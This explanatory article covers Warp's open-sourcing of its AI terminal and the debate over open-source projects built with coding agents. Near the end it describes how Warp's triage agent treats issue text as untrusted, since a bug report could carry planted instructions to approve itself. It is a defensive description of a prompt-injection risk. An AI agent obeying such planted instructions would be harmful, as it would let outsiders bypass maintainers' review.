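# Warp's open-source release of its AI terminal, with OpenAI as sponsor

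## What Warp is and what it released in April 2026

Warp is a program for software developers, made by a New York company of the same name. It began as a terminal, a program in which a user types text commands and reads the output, and over about five years it expanded to run AI models that write code. On 28 April 2026 the company published the source code of its client, the part of Warp that runs on the user's own machine, and invited the public to help develop it. The company intended AI agents to do most of the planning, coding and testing, while people supplied ideas, gave direction and checked the work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, joined as founding sponsor.

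### Terminals, agents and repositories

Developers do much of their work by typing commands into a terminal instead of clicking, for example to list the files in a folder, start a program or copy a project to a server. In Console's *Interview with Zach Lloyd*, Warp's founder said the terminal and the code editor are the two tools a visitor is likely to see open on any developer's desk. He also called the terminal hard to learn and configure.

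A coding agent is an AI model that carries out software tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. If a developer asks one to fix a crash, for example, it searches the project for the relevant files, runs the program to reproduce the crash, changes some lines and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it reads the error messages and tries again. Nearly every step is a typed command with a text reply, so the terminal is a convenient place to run these agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all run there.

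A repository stores a project's code and the history of every change to it. Warp's repository is on GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source software. Anyone with an account can file an issue, which is a public bug report or feature request. To change the code itself, a contributor submits a pull request (PR), a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge into the official version or reject. In a traditional open-source project, volunteers write many of these changes by hand.

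### From terminal to agentic development environment

Lloyd founded Warp in June 2020, according to *Transforming the Command Line at Warp Speed*, a profile by Sequoia Capital, one of Warp's investors. He had previously been principal engineer for Google Sheets and the Google Docs suite. In its press release on the open-sourcing, Warp (2026) listed its other backers as GV (Google's venture arm), Marc Benioff of Salesforce, Dylan Field of Figma and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman was therefore already an investor in Warp when OpenAI, which he runs, sponsored the release.

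Warp's first public version was only a terminal. When Lloyd presented it in April 2022, he complained that after 20 years of programming he still found it hard to copy a command's output. Warp grouped each command with its output so that users could copy or share them together. Its input line behaved like a code editor, with a movable cursor, selections and completion menus. It also had a small AI feature that suggested commands. Warp ran only on Macs and required a login. The company hoped that people who liked it would get their employers to pay for team features.

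AI then became the main part of the product. Lloyd told Changelog, a podcast network for developers, that people were already asking Warp's assistant to write scripts and debug compiler errors. The assistant relied on OpenAI's models, and he was wary of leaving it on all the time because so much sensitive information passes through a terminal. Linux and Windows versions followed. In June 2025 the company released Warp 2.0, which it billed as "the first Agentic Development Environment", or ADE. Lloyd described it in Sequoia Capital's *Making the Case for the Terminal as AI's Workbench* as "a terminal with agents built in". The company expected developers to increasingly prompt for code instead of typing it. In the new version they could start several agents at once, watch their progress and correct the diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed.

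By early 2026 Warp also had Oz, a proprietary cloud platform for running and coordinating coding agents, and the company now expects to earn its money from it. On release day Lloyd wrote in *Warp is now open-source*, a thread started by meetpateltech on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that "our business is our agent and orchestrator, not our terminal". Two later products can be used without Warp's terminal. *Introducing the Warp Agent CLI* (Lloyd, 2026), published in August, presents Warp's agent as a standalone tool that works in competitors' terminals. The conference page for *How Software Factories Improve Themselves* (Gupta, 2026), a talk by Warp's Suraj Gupta, describes Warp Factories, a system for moving work from a request to a reviewed pull request.

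### How many people use it

Published figures for Warp's user base are inconsistent. On release day, Warp claimed "nearly a million active developers" on its blog, but omitted "active" from the nearly one million in its press release. OpenAI repeated the figure a month later in a customer story, *Warp’s big bet on building open source with GPT‑5.5* (2026). The notes to Robby and Tim's *Open Sourcing Warp’s Terminal*, a podcast interview with Lloyd, round it up to 1 million users.

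Yet in May, on a page that already carried a banner about the release, Warp told prospective customers that over 700,000 developers trusted it. Elsewhere in its marketing, Warp specified that it was counting professional software developers who use the program every month. In July, Warp's press page gave the number as "more than 800,000 developers". When the news site BleepingComputer covered a security breach in October, it found a figure of at least 800,000 users on Warp's website, according to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026).

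These figures appear to come from Warp itself. Growth can't explain the spread, since some of the lower numbers were on display after the higher ones. Part of the gap probably comes from a narrower definition (professionals, monthly) and part from out-of-date web pages. The company's own counts can't be narrowed much beyond a range of 700,000 to a million.

### Four years of promises

Warp had talked about opening its code since its public beta. On 5 April 2022 Lloyd introduced the program on Hacker News under his username, zachlloyd. He said the company would first open its interface framework, the code that draws windows and text on the screen, and "then parts and potentially all of our client" (zachlloyd, 2022, *Show HN*). In the README, the introductory page of its repository, Warp gave the same plan and added that the server, which runs on its own machines, would stay closed "for now".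 The company was slightly firmer on the launch site Product Hunt, where it said it planned to open the client eventually and left out "potentially".

Warp left the README's promise unchanged when it began to advertise a terminal "with AI built in", and the same sentences were still there shortly before the 2026 release. Throughout that time the repository was "issues-only". People could report bugs there, but it held no client code, and nobody outside Warp could read the program's source.

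Lloyd explained his hesitation in a long-running discussion on Warp's GitHub page and to Changelog. On GitHub, his best guess was that Warp would use a licence more restrictive than the usual open-source ones. The interface framework would have to wait until Warp supported more than one operating system, so that outsiders did not start depending on a design that still had to change. He told Changelog that open source was a "one-way valve" because a startup can't take back its code once it has published it. He said the "plan of record" was to open-source, but he did not want to commit publicly to releasing the entire client. The host disagreed that the move was irreversible and pointed to Sentry, which had started out more open and later moved to a more restrictive licence. Around mid-2024, Warp said in a GitHub notice that it was still working out whether to open the program at all.

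Many users in the GitHub discussion objected to this, mostly because they didn't trust a closed terminal with the passwords and other secrets that developers type into it. One said that relying on a closed terminal was like relying on a proprietary compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, and was too dangerous whatever its features. Several also objected to the compulsory login, which Warp dropped in November 2024, judging by the post dates in Plushcap's *Warp on HN*. Some users disagreed with the critics, including one who thought that paid outside audits might give better assurance than published code, and that a sustainable business mattered more than opening the code immediately.

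The person who had started the discussion wanted a binding commitment from Warp, such as to release the code once it reached a certain number of installs. After waiting three years, that person added to the original post on Warp's page that the program "will likely never be source-available or open source".

That prediction was wrong, but Warp's own account is also too generous. In the April 2026 announcement, Lloyd wrote that "the plan was always to open source the client" and cited the Show HN post. That post promised only the framework and described open-sourcing the whole client as a possibility, and Lloyd later declined to promise Changelog more than that. FOSS Force, a news site about free software, wrote that the lack of progress had begun to weaken Warp's support among open-source users. Warp eventually released the framework together with the client, rather than first, as planned.

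### What Warp published on 28 April

Warp released the client's code, including the interface framework. It's FOSS's *Good News! AI-first Warp Terminal is Now Open Source* reported that most of the code is under the AGPL v3, while two interface packages are under the more permissive MIT licence. The AGPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version, or offers one over a network, to share its source. Warp did not release the server, Oz or the code's change history. One Hacker News commenter had hoped to build a plain terminal from the version before the AI features, and was sorry to find the history missing. Another, who had once open-sourced a private codebase, found this unsurprising because someone would have to check years of old changes before making them public.

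Warp announced OpenAI as the repository's founding sponsor and said that OpenAI's GPT models run the agents that work there. Contributors may use other coding agents, though Warp prefers them to use Oz. Help Net Security's *Warp open sources its AI terminal client* noted that Warp's team remains responsible for guiding what gets built and when.

Users had been able to file issues for years, but Warp had made its decisions in private. From 28 April, it used public GitHub issues as what Lloyd called the "source of truth" for tracking features. He also promised to publish the roadmap and hold technical and product discussions in the open. Users could file requests from inside the program or on GitHub.

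Lloyd said Warp was opening its code now because agents had made code easy to write, but people still had to decide what to build and check the result, and Warp had too few of them. *Warp's gamble* (The New Stack, 2026) says companies usually do the reverse, starting with an open-source project and turning it into a product.

### What came with the code

Warp shipped several product changes on the same day:

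- Support for more open models, meaning models whose trained weights anyone can download. The new ones included Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen, all from Chinese developers.
- A setting named "auto (open)", which picks an open model to suit each task.
- A choice of interface. A user can have just a terminal, a terminal with a few aids such as a file tree and a view of changed lines, or the full ADE with built-in agents.
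- A settings file, which Lloyd himself called long overdue. It lets users and agents change the configuration by editing text, and carry it from one machine to another.

Warp also made its Oz-driven way of handling contributions available to other open-source projects.

The choice of interface addressed a complaint that had grown as Warp added AI features. One Hacker News user wanted a lightweight Warp without them, and Lloyd pointed to a single control that turns them all off. He added that only the AI and team features require a login, so the plain terminal works without one. Some users wanted more than the new models and asked, under the announcement on Warp's GitHub page, to connect models of their own choosing. Warp later let individuals on the free plan use their own OpenAI, Anthropic or Google access keys, and added support for other compatible services. At that point, it was still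 only planning direct connections to models on the user's own machine.

GitHub users can "star" a repository, which bookmarks it and adds one to a public counter. *Warp Goes Open-Source* (Bob, 2026), a post that also promotes the rival agent gptme, reported "38,584 stars in 24 hours", but that number is the counter's total. Warp put the code into the repository it had used for bug reports since at least 2022, which already had about 25,000 stars before the release. If both figures are right, the repository gained roughly 13,500 stars on the first day, still a large number for a developer tool. The total of almost 65,000 that Robby and Tim gave later in the year also includes the 25,000 stars from people who had starred the bug tracker of a closed program.

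## The arguments for and against an open project built by agents

Lloyd's reason for opening Warp, the shortage of people to direct and check the agents' work, is one step in a longer argument. In Warp's announcement he named two tasks that now hold development up: writing specs, which describe what a change should do and how to build it, and verifying that the finished change behaves as it should. The argument goes roughly like this:

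1. Agents can now do most of the coding, and do it well.
2. Warp's own staff can't write specs and verify changes at the pace the company wants.
3. Warp's users can do some of that work.
4. So Warp will improve faster if it publishes its code and gives users agents that already know their way around it.

Critics have mostly left the claim about coding alone and gone after the rest.

### How Warp expects openness to speed things up

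The claim about coding has some support from outside the company. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimated that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminals that he has maintained for seven years. The first AI-written fixes he found, in other people's copies of his code, patched symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, AI-written fixes have started "landing in the right ballpark", although the first attempt often still needs work.

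Lloyd goes further, writing that Warp now trusts the code Oz produces under the company's rules and checks, so anyone who contributes "should have a high chance of success". If he is right, a contributor's own programming skill matters much less than it used to.

Warp's *The virtuous loop of open, automated development*, an essay from the same day, describes what users could contribute. In a closed company, a user's complaint goes into a feedback channel, waits to be sorted, and may eventually reach an employee who can fix it. In an open project, the same user can ask an agent for a prototype, which the team and other users can try at once. The team refines and approves the idea, Oz builds the final version, and staff and users verify it together. The better product then attracts more users, who bring more ideas. Warp calls this process Open Agentic Development.

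The essay's author didn't think publishing code would be enough to start this loop. A company also has to supply agents that can plan, write and verify changes in that particular codebase. With such agents, the author wrote, a user doesn't need to learn to code, only to express how the product should work.

Lloyd described another loop, which benefits Warp more directly. If the company relies on agents to run its own repository, it has to get good at coordinating them, giving them memory and handing work between them, which are the capabilities it sells.

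Lloyd was open about the commercial motive. He said Warp competes with closed products from richer companies and can't match them on price or "massively subsidize usage", so it needs a better product and more enthusiastic users. When a Hacker News commenter named those competitors as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with built-in AI), Lloyd agreed. Codex belongs to OpenAI, Warp's sponsor. Lloyd also argued that nobody else offered a full-featured open agentic development environment (ADE), and that developers ought to have a say in how such tools turn out.

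If Warp can't afford to subsidise its users, that explains why it would risk an open project built by agents. But it's no reason to expect the project to work, since Warp may not be able to afford enough reviewers either.

The boldest claim in Warp's essay is that well-tuned agent infrastructure such as Oz "will manage code better in the long run than humans". Open projects that accept many machine-written changes risk a tangled codebase that nobody can follow. The author wrote that this would have been the top worry six months earlier but no longer was, citing Warp's heavy investment in Oz's understanding of the code, its ability to verify changes, and a process of writing a spec first and checking against it afterwards. The author even felt safer building in public this way than with human contributors alone. The claim is a forecast by a company that sells the infrastructure, and the essay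 gives no measurements to support it. It could still be right, but it usually takes years to tell whether a codebase has been well maintained, and Warp's has been open for seven months.

### Whose project is it?

Some developers doubted from the first hours that Warp was creating a community project. In the Hacker News thread *Warp is now open-source*, the user arionmiles suspected that the company's funding was drying up and called the release a "last ditch effort to have the 'community' build their product for them". The same user wondered whether Warp wanted outsiders to maintain its first product while it moved on to something else. Another user, sudb, asked whether the company hoped that a leading AI lab would buy it, or planned to make its money by charging for the use of AI models.

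Lloyd replied in that exchange that Warp's business is its agent and orchestrator, not its terminal. This implies that Warp has no need to charge for the terminal, but it also confirms the critics' description of the arrangement, in which outsiders improve the free part and the company earns its money from the part they can't see or change.

Lloyd's own premises strengthen this objection. If agents have made code easy to produce, and judgement and checking are now scarce, then Warp is asking volunteers to supply the scarce part. It receives free product management and testing, rather than the free code a company might receive from a traditional open-source project, and keeps the final say over what goes in.

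Volunteers do get something in return, since anyone who dislikes Warp's direction can now copy the client and develop a separate version. The user miav was delighted by the release, having found no other terminal that made it so easy to edit a long command, and now felt more or less sure of keeping that convenience "without being forced into more AI crap". The value of being able to copy the client depends on how well the copy works without Warp's servers.

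arionmiles also doubted that the arrangement could last, because AI companies were subsidising the price of their models and that support was disappearing. For now OpenAI shields Warp from some of this cost. The essay ends by thanking it for sponsoring the use of Oz at Warp.

Other complaints on Hacker News were about the product and the company's record. Some users objected that Warp had built on Alacritty, an open-source terminal, without giving its developers money. Lloyd replied that Alacritty's developers had helped with the early work and that he was grateful. Many users said the program had become overwhelming. Sytten called it a great terminal but complained of having to open the settings after every update to switch off new AI features or undo layout changes.

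Lloyd replied that Warp tries to have firm views about defaults and let people customise the rest. One critic thought more settings would make things worse, because nobody seemed to have decided what Warp was supposed to be.

An open project that can build any idea with little effort could make this much worse. The essay warns of a "Frankenstein product" bloated with features that only a few people want, and proposes editing as the remedy. A user's wish for a feature doesn't mean it belongs in the app, so one of the core team's main jobs becomes selecting contributions and fitting them into a coherent whole.

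That is a sensible answer to bloat, and most successful open-source projects do something similar. But it weakens the claim that the community shapes the product, because the more firmly Warp edits, the closer its users come to only making suggestions, however good their tools are. It also gives more work to the core team, whose shortage of time was the reason for opening the code.

### Specs from people who don't know the code

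Two weeks after the release, Warp presented the open-source project on Product Hunt. In the discussion under Messina's *Warp Open-Source*, a developer named Alex Isa raised what is probably the best technical objection to the plan. "[S]pecs go bad upstream," Isa wrote, "and Oz can't catch what wasn't asked for." When Isa works alone with an agent, writing the prompt already takes longer than reading the resulting change, even though Isa knows that codebase well. Most of Warp's contributors won't know its codebase well.

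In a hypothetical example, a user writes a clear spec for a command that wipes the terminal's history, not knowing that another feature reads that history to restore a session after a crash. An agent builds what the spec describes, and its code passes the tests it wrote from the spec. A second agent compares the code with the spec and finds no fault. Both checks miss the conflict because the spec doesn't mention the other feature. A better coding model won't necessarily help, because the code already does what the user asked for. An agent that knows the codebase thoroughly might notice the conflict, and Warp says it has built this ability into Oz, but Isa argues that nobody should count on it.

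Petra Donka of Warp agreed that specs were where things could drift, and said she would keep a close eye on this too. She added that Warp's team reviews and adjusts contributors' specs before any implementation starts, to catch misaligned goals and missing constraints.

Another user asked how Warp balanced automation against developers' need for control. Safia Abdalla, also of Warp, described three places where people intervene:

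- Maintainers decide whether an issue is complicated enough to need a spec or can go straight to code.
- Each repository has its own instruction files, which tell the agents how to sort issues, write specs and review changes.
- Maintainers can call on Oz in any pull request to adjust it. Abdalla said the team did this "all the time" to get contributors' changes over the last stretch.

These replies largely answer the worry about quality. A Warp engineer who reads the history-wiping spec may well remember the crash-recovery feature. But Warp has answered Isa by assigning its own staff to the job, and Lloyd said the company lacked staff time. Abdalla's last point suggests the same problem, because if staff regularly finish contributors' pull requests, outsiders have taken over less of the checking than the plan assumes.

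Chris Messina, who posted the launch, wondered how fast Warp would approve pull requests. Donka replied that the team had been continually changing its internal processes for two weeks to keep up with the repository. She expected the changes to continue.

### Maintainers who ration their attention

Other open-source projects have also received large numbers of AI-written contributions, but without a company paying their maintainers, and many have responded by restricting who can contribute. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) links the growth in contributions to how easy it has become to generate code, but reviewing code hasn't become easier at the same rate.

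The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) describes the problem for a large volunteer project, a free video game engine. Pull requests now take less effort to make, so more arrive, but each takes as much work to review as before, and the number of qualified reviewers hasn't changed. The foundation admitted that it had been short of reviewers for years and had been able to ignore the shortage.

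It also argued that volunteers put up with the tedium of reviewing partly because they are teaching a newcomer who may one day review code too. If the newcomer just passes the comments to a machine, that teaching is lost, and pull request counts don't measure the loss. De Icaza uses the name "Promptsplainers" for people he has met who paste a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and paste its answer back without looking into the problem themselves.

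The developers of webpack, a tool that packages code for websites, call unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because the people who receive it have to do the design and review work.

Ghostty makes a particularly good comparison with Warp. It is also a terminal, and several people in the Hacker News thread use it instead. Lloyd said there that he was talking to its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, about using Ghostty to draw the terminal inside Warp. As of spring 2026, Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* set these rules for outsiders:

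- Contributors must disclose all use of AI, including which tool they used and how much of the work it did.
- They must fully understand their code. Anyone who can't explain it without AI's help should not contribute.
- A person must review and edit any AI-written text in issues and discussions before posting it.
- AI may produce text and code, but no images, video or audio.
- People who submit bad work that clearly comes from AI go on a public list, which blocks them from contributing again. Other projects may use the list too.

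Maintainers are exempt from all of this because they have already shown good judgement. Ghostty's developers write in the policy that they use plenty of AI themselves, and they blame "the people, not the tools". Under the project's contribution guide, newcomers must also describe their plan in their own words and wait for a maintainer to vouch for them. Until then, the project automatically closes any pull request they open. In January, Ghostty screened the task rather than the person, accepting AI-written changes from outsiders only for issues that maintainers had already approved.

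Hashimoto (2026), in *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation*, called himself a heavy user of AI who is frustrated by its effects on open source. The project he was funding, the programming language Zig, forbids all AI-written contributions, a policy he respects but doesn't fully agree with. On 2 December 2026, Open Source Says No, a site that catalogues such bans, listed 30 projects, including well-known ones such as the video downloader yt-dlp and the browser engine Servo. Because the site only collects bans, it can't show how common they are.

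De Icaza, however, thinks disclosure rules punish honest people and teach others to keep quiet. He tried to give Godot a small bug fix that his team had already tested in production, and the project rejected it after he disclosed that he had used AI. His team has 60 to 80 similar improvements in its private copy of Godot, and he says AI has made private copies so easy to maintain that he can leave the improvements there.

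*AI disclosures provide no value* (Seanmonstar, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. The open-source developer Sean McArthur, who wrote it, can usually recognise AI-written work without a label and may merge it if it is good. McArthur therefore sees no value in the label, and instead trusts people who have done good work before. Ghostty's position is closer to this than it looks, because its exemption for maintainers rests on the same idea.

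### Bluefin, where agents brought more work

Bluefin, a desktop version of the Linux operating system, is the closest thing to a test of Warp's plan at another project. It uses Hive, a system that organizes agents like a development team. In *You will be busier by a lot*, Biberovic (2026) interviewed Bluefin's co-founder Jorge Castro in November about running the project with agents. Castro said that work that once took him six months now takes six hours.

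Castro's warnings were mostly about review. He said a project that adopts agents before it has a working review process will fail, and that their speed makes it tempting to skip that step. Bluefin therefore has "human gates", partly inspired by Ghostty's. Five agents and two people review each pull request before it reaches Castro.

Even so, he faces about 300 pending items every day and has had to give up his habit of clearing the queue. The project merges about 1,600 pull requests a month. He now handles pending items in batches by area of the code, and describes the job as managing queues instead of individual issues and pull requests.

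A steady queue of 300 is less alarming than it sounds, because at 1,600 merged changes a month, or about 53 a day, it represents a little under six days' work. Many volunteer projects would be happy with that. Bluefin's experience supports Lloyd's point that a project with agents can get through far more changes, but not the hope that the people in charge will have less to do.

Castro also created a "triage" role for contributors who label issues but can't review or merge anything. Before that, he said, a person either landed code or didn't. Some members who used to sit idle now have something to do. He no longer insists that users file proper bug reports, since an agent can now search the project's chat channels for real problems. Both changes fit Lloyd's view that users can contribute more than code. People still have to earn a reviewer's trust slowly, and Castro was clear that having an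 agent doesn't speed this up.

### When more contributors help, and when they add to the queue

Lloyd's conclusion doesn't follow from the scarcity of review alone. Warp already had plenty of ideas, since users had been filing requests for years and Lloyd mentioned "the long tail of our backlog". New contributors relieve a shortage of review only if they save the maintainers more time than they take up.

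In a hypothetical example, a company's maintainers have 40 hours a week to review pull requests, and each one takes them an hour. Staff submit 25 a week. After the company opens its code, outsiders with agents submit another 60 a week.

| Invented case | Review hours needed per week | Hours available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 25 | 40 | 15 hours to spare |
| Open to everyone | 25 + 60 = 85 | 40 | Queue grows by 45 pull requests a week |
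| Maintainers spend 5 minutes on each outside idea before anyone codes it, and approve 10 of the 60 | 25 + 5 + 10 = 40 | 40 | Keeps up, but turns away 50 ideas |
| Contributors test so well that each outside pull request takes a maintainer 15 minutes | 25 + 15 = 40 | 40 | Keeps up with all 85 |
| 12 contributors review for 5 hours each, and each needs an hour of a maintainer's help | 85 + 12 = 97 | 40 + 60 = 100 | Keeps up with all 85 |

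If the company opens its code and changes nothing else, it has 450 pull requests waiting after ten weeks. Better coding agents don't reduce this backlog and probably enlarge it, because they let more people submit more pull requests.

Screening ideas early is the most dependable of the remedies because it works even if contributors are careless. Warp does a version of this by labelling which issues are ready for a spec or for code. But reading a spec takes longer than giving an idea a quick yes or no. Suppose a maintainer needs 20 minutes to read a spec, and catching a bad one saves an hour of reviewing the wrong code. If that were the only benefit, reading specs would save time only when more than a third of them were bad. If a good spec also shortened the later code review by ten minutes, the threshold would fall to a fifth. The worse the contributors' specs are, the more time Warp saves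 by reading them first, so Isa's worry is the best argument for the extra step.

Agents could help most by reducing the work each review takes. De Icaza runs review agents from two companies on every contribution before he reads it closely, and they regularly find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He pays for this himself because many contributors can't afford the best models. But an agent's review saves time only if the maintainer then reads less, which requires trusting both the agent and whoever wrote the spec. De Icaza still considers the final decision his job, and he concedes that a project with a few overstretched maintainers will struggle to scale up this kind of review.

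Turning contributors into reviewers is the only remedy in the table that adds human hours, and it is the slowest. Godot's complaint is most relevant here because people who let an agent answer every comment don't learn the codebase, so a project can have hundreds of contributors and still gain no reviewers. Trusting more contributors also carries a security risk. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that in two well-known attacks, the backdoor in the compression tool xz and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from accounts their projects already trusted. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict pull requests to people they have added to the project. Chiang thinks this deals with the volume of bad submissions but not with trust, and that projects still lack review capacity and careful control of permissions.

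Warp has an advantage over Ghostty and Godot because it pays its reviewers. Hashimoto maintains Ghostty in his free time, and a demoralised volunteer can stop more easily than Warp's staff can. Warp can also hire more reviewers if the open project brings in enough customers.

The table also gives every pull request equal weight, which is unfair to Lloyd. De Icaza argues that each one shows a real user ran into a problem and cared enough to work on a fix. He considers that a much better guide than his own wish list, even when he has to rewrite the code. A project could improve faster without merging more changes, by choosing better ones.

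But this defence doesn't require outsiders to submit any code. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that some projects, including the drawing tool tldraw, now refuse outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes. Others use teams of agents to process what the community sends. Vercel, a web-hosting company, began using them for its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, after the backlog had reached more than 1,000 issues and almost 800 pull requests. The maintainers who refuse outside pull requests share Lloyd's belief that code is easy to produce, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it, that a stranger's code is hardly worth reviewing.

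Warp accepts outside pull requests but prefers that contributors use Oz, which has the company's own instructions and checks built in. That should make the results more uniform and therefore quicker to review, but it also makes the community's work depend on a closed product.

### Where the sides disagree about facts

Some of this dispute is about values, such as whether a company may fairly ask volunteers to test a product that helps it sell another one. Much of the rest comes down to four questions that evidence could answer:

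1. How much of the work in Warp's repository do agents do, how good is it, and how much of the staff's time does each merged change still take? Lloyd needs the last figure to be falling.
2. How much of Warp can outsiders run, change and take elsewhere without the company's closed services?
3. What does OpenAI give the project, what does it get in return, and could Warp afford to run its agents without a sponsor?
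4. What has happened to security and users' data since the release? Donka told Product Hunt that outside changes go through the same review and testing as the staff's own, and that this is how Warp keeps security tight.

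## How an idea becomes merged code in Warp's repository

Whether agents save Warp's staff any time depends on who does each job between a user's idea and the finished code. Warp has published the rules in CONTRIBUTING.md, the contribution guide in its repository, and in the instruction files that its agents read. A change normally goes through these stages:

1. A user files an issue.
2. Oz triages it, which means sorting it and looking for a likely cause.
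3. Someone marks the issue as ready for a spec or for code.
4. If it is a new feature, someone writes a spec and Warp's team approves it.
5. Someone writes the code and opens a pull request.
6. Oz reviews the code. A Warp engineer then reviews it too, and Warp merges it.

In its press release, Warp gave Oz almost all of this work, including planning, coding and opening pull requests. But in the guide's flowchart, Warp assigns three steps to the contributor: filing the issue, opening a pull request with the spec, and opening another with the code. Warp's team or Oz handles triage, design mock-ups, review and merging. Contributors may have an agent do the writing, even Oz if Warp agrees, but by default they are responsible for getting it done.

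### Filing an issue

The quickest way to file an issue is to type /feedback inside Warp, which opens a public GitHub issue with logs and details of the user's system attached. Warp's documentation also lists a feedback dialog in the program and GitHub itself. Warp asks people who find a security hole to report it privately.

Warp wants bug reports to include the steps that reproduce the bug, what the user expected, what happened, and the versions of Warp and the operating system. It wants feature requests to explain who has the problem and why the current behaviour isn't good enough before proposing a solution. The desired behaviour only needs a rough sketch at this stage.

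### What Oz does with a new issue

The day after the release, Warp (2026) used Oz to write up how the automation works. GitHub notifies a small web service of a new issue, and the service starts an agent in the cloud and posts a progress comment on the issue. As Warp describes it, the service checks on the agent every minute and adds a link to the live session so the person who filed the issue can watch the agent work. When the agent finishes, the service posts the result.

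The agent follows a file of instructions called *triage-issue*, which Warp wrote for any project that uses Oz. It has the agent do roughly the following:

- Separate what the reporter saw from what the reporter thinks caused it.
- Decide whether the issue is a bug, a feature request, a documentation problem or too vague to classify.
- Read the most relevant code, list the files probably involved and look for a cause. The agent has to admit weak evidence, and it may not treat the reporter's diagnosis as confirmed.
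- Rate how reproducible the problem is: high, medium, low or unknown.
- Search all the open issues for duplicates.
- Choose labels, including one for the affected area, such as terminal input or agent conversations.

For bugs visible on screen, Warp has another set of instructions, *reproduce-bug-report*. An agent can use them to operate the program, try to trigger the bug and record the screen.

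If something is still unclear, the agent may ask the reporter questions, but only about things it can't find out from the code, the documentation or the web. If the problem is visual, it should first ask for a screenshot or a short video. The general instructions allow five questions. Warp cut this to two in *triage-issue-local*, a companion file for its own repository, and the answer to each must be able to change the labels, the choice of owner or the reproducibility rating. Once the reporter replies, the agent runs again and repeats only the questions that are still open.

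The agent marks an issue as a duplicate only if it finds at least two likely matches, so a report with only one earlier match goes through as new unless a person notices. This makes the agent less likely to mislabel a new report as a duplicate, but it leaves more duplicates in the list.

Warp also tells the agent to treat everything in an issue as untrusted and to ignore any instructions there. Otherwise, someone could file a bug report containing instructions to approve it. As a further precaution, the agent writes its findings to a file instead of changing the issue directly. The web service then turns the findings into labels and a comment, leaving the reporter's original text unchanged.

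No one at Warp has to do anything up to this point, although a maintainer can correct the agent's work at any time.

### Bugs, features and readiness labels

A triaged issue isn't necessarily open for work. Warp uses labels to show its state:

- **ready-to-spec:** Warp understands the problem but hasn't settled the design, and anyone may write a spec. Only feature requests get this label.
- **ready-to-implement:** anyone may write the code.
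- **needs-mocks:** contributors should wait for Warp's team to draw the design.
- **warp:reserved-internal:** Warp's team is keeping the work for itself.

A feature normally needs a spec, and then permission, before anyone writes code. Warp warns that discussion alone doesn't count as approval. Bug fixes usually don't need a spec, which makes sense because everyone already agrees that a program shouldn't crash when it opens, while people may disagree about how a new kind of tab should behave.

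Several people can work on the same issue, because the labels don't reserve it for anyone. Warp says "the best implementation wins through normal review", so two contributors could each spend a weekend building the same feature, and one person's work would go unused.

Warp soon became more selective about which bugs it considered ready to implement. In an early version of the guide, from no later than 4 May, Warp wrote that "All bugs are marked as ready-to-implement", and contributors didn't need to wait for the label once Oz or a maintainer had confirmed the bug. By the end of May, Warp was telling the triage agent to judge each bug separately. The label was only for bugs that the agent could reproduce or easily check, and that seemed to need a narrow fix with no spec, mock-up or long investigation. By 19 June, Warp had added a similar test to the guide.

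Suppose a user reports that Warp sometimes becomes slow after a few hours. Under the first rule, anyone could have submitted a fix once triage had confirmed the bug, and a coding agent would readily have produced one. The later rule requires someone to find out what is slow before anyone can submit a fix.

### Who may apply the labels

Warp's documents are inconsistent about whether an agent may mark an issue as ready. As of 1 May, the general triage instructions, *triage-issue*, forbade it. They reserved the two readiness labels "for human maintainers", and a project's own companion file couldn't change that. According to the guide, Warp's team applies the labels. In an introduction to the repository that was current in August, Warp still wrote that a maintainer reviews each issue and may add a readiness label.

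But by 6 May, Warp's *Labels*, the repository's list of labels, included one for issues that an automated agent had marked ready to implement and another for those it had marked ready for a spec. The companion file from the end of May goes further and has the agent apply the ready-to-implement label itself, contrary to the general instructions it is supposed to follow. Warp teaches the same practice to other projects. In its tutorial *Setting up a Skill-based improvement loop*, the agent labels a sample feature request as ready to implement. Another tutorial, *Build a triage agent*, lets a project write its own "definition of readiness" for the agent to use.

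Maintainers can apply either label, and since May Warp has also wanted its agent to pick out simple bugs that are ready for code. The agent's choice may not always take effect, because the agent only proposes labels and the web service could discard the forbidden ones.

A wrong label hardly matters for a simple bug, since at worst it leads to a pull request that Oz or an engineer turns down. It matters more for features, because choosing which ones to invite is a large part of the editing that Lloyd called the core team's job. If an agent labeled too many of them, outside contributors would think Warp wants their ideas when nobody at Warp has looked at them.

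### Two files before any code

A spec consists of two text files, which the author submits in a pull request. The first, product.md, describes the behaviour a user should see and leaves out how to build it. Its core is a numbered list of statements that someone can test. For an invented feature that lets users pin a tab, the list might begin like this:

1. When the user pins a tab, it moves to the left of all unpinned tabs.
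2. "Close all tabs" leaves pinned tabs open.
3. Pinned tabs reopen when the user restarts Warp.

Warp also wants the list to cover what happens if something fails or the user cancels halfway or goes offline, and whether people with disabilities can use the feature. The second file, tech.md, describes how the relevant code works now, what the author would change, and how to test each numbered statement.

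Contributors can write these files by hand or have any agent draft them with Warp's spec-writing instructions. They can also ask Oz to draft them. According to *Warp Rethinks Agentic Open Source Development*, an article on the news site Techstrong.ai, a contributor mentions "@Oz" in a GitHub comment and gets a pull request with both files. The contributor then checks that the files match the original idea, edits them if necessary and submits them to Warp's team.

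Anyone can join the discussion on the pull request. Once the plan is settled, the "plan-approved" label triggers a workflow that can start Oz on the code. The code usually goes into the same pull request as the spec, so the feature's whole history is in one place.

In *CEO Zach Lloyd on the Benefits of Open Sourcing Warp*, Lloyd (2026) wrote that agreeing on specs is among the things that most reduce maintainers' burden. Without that agreement, he wrote, "you're debugging intent at the PR stage, which is where maintainers burn out."

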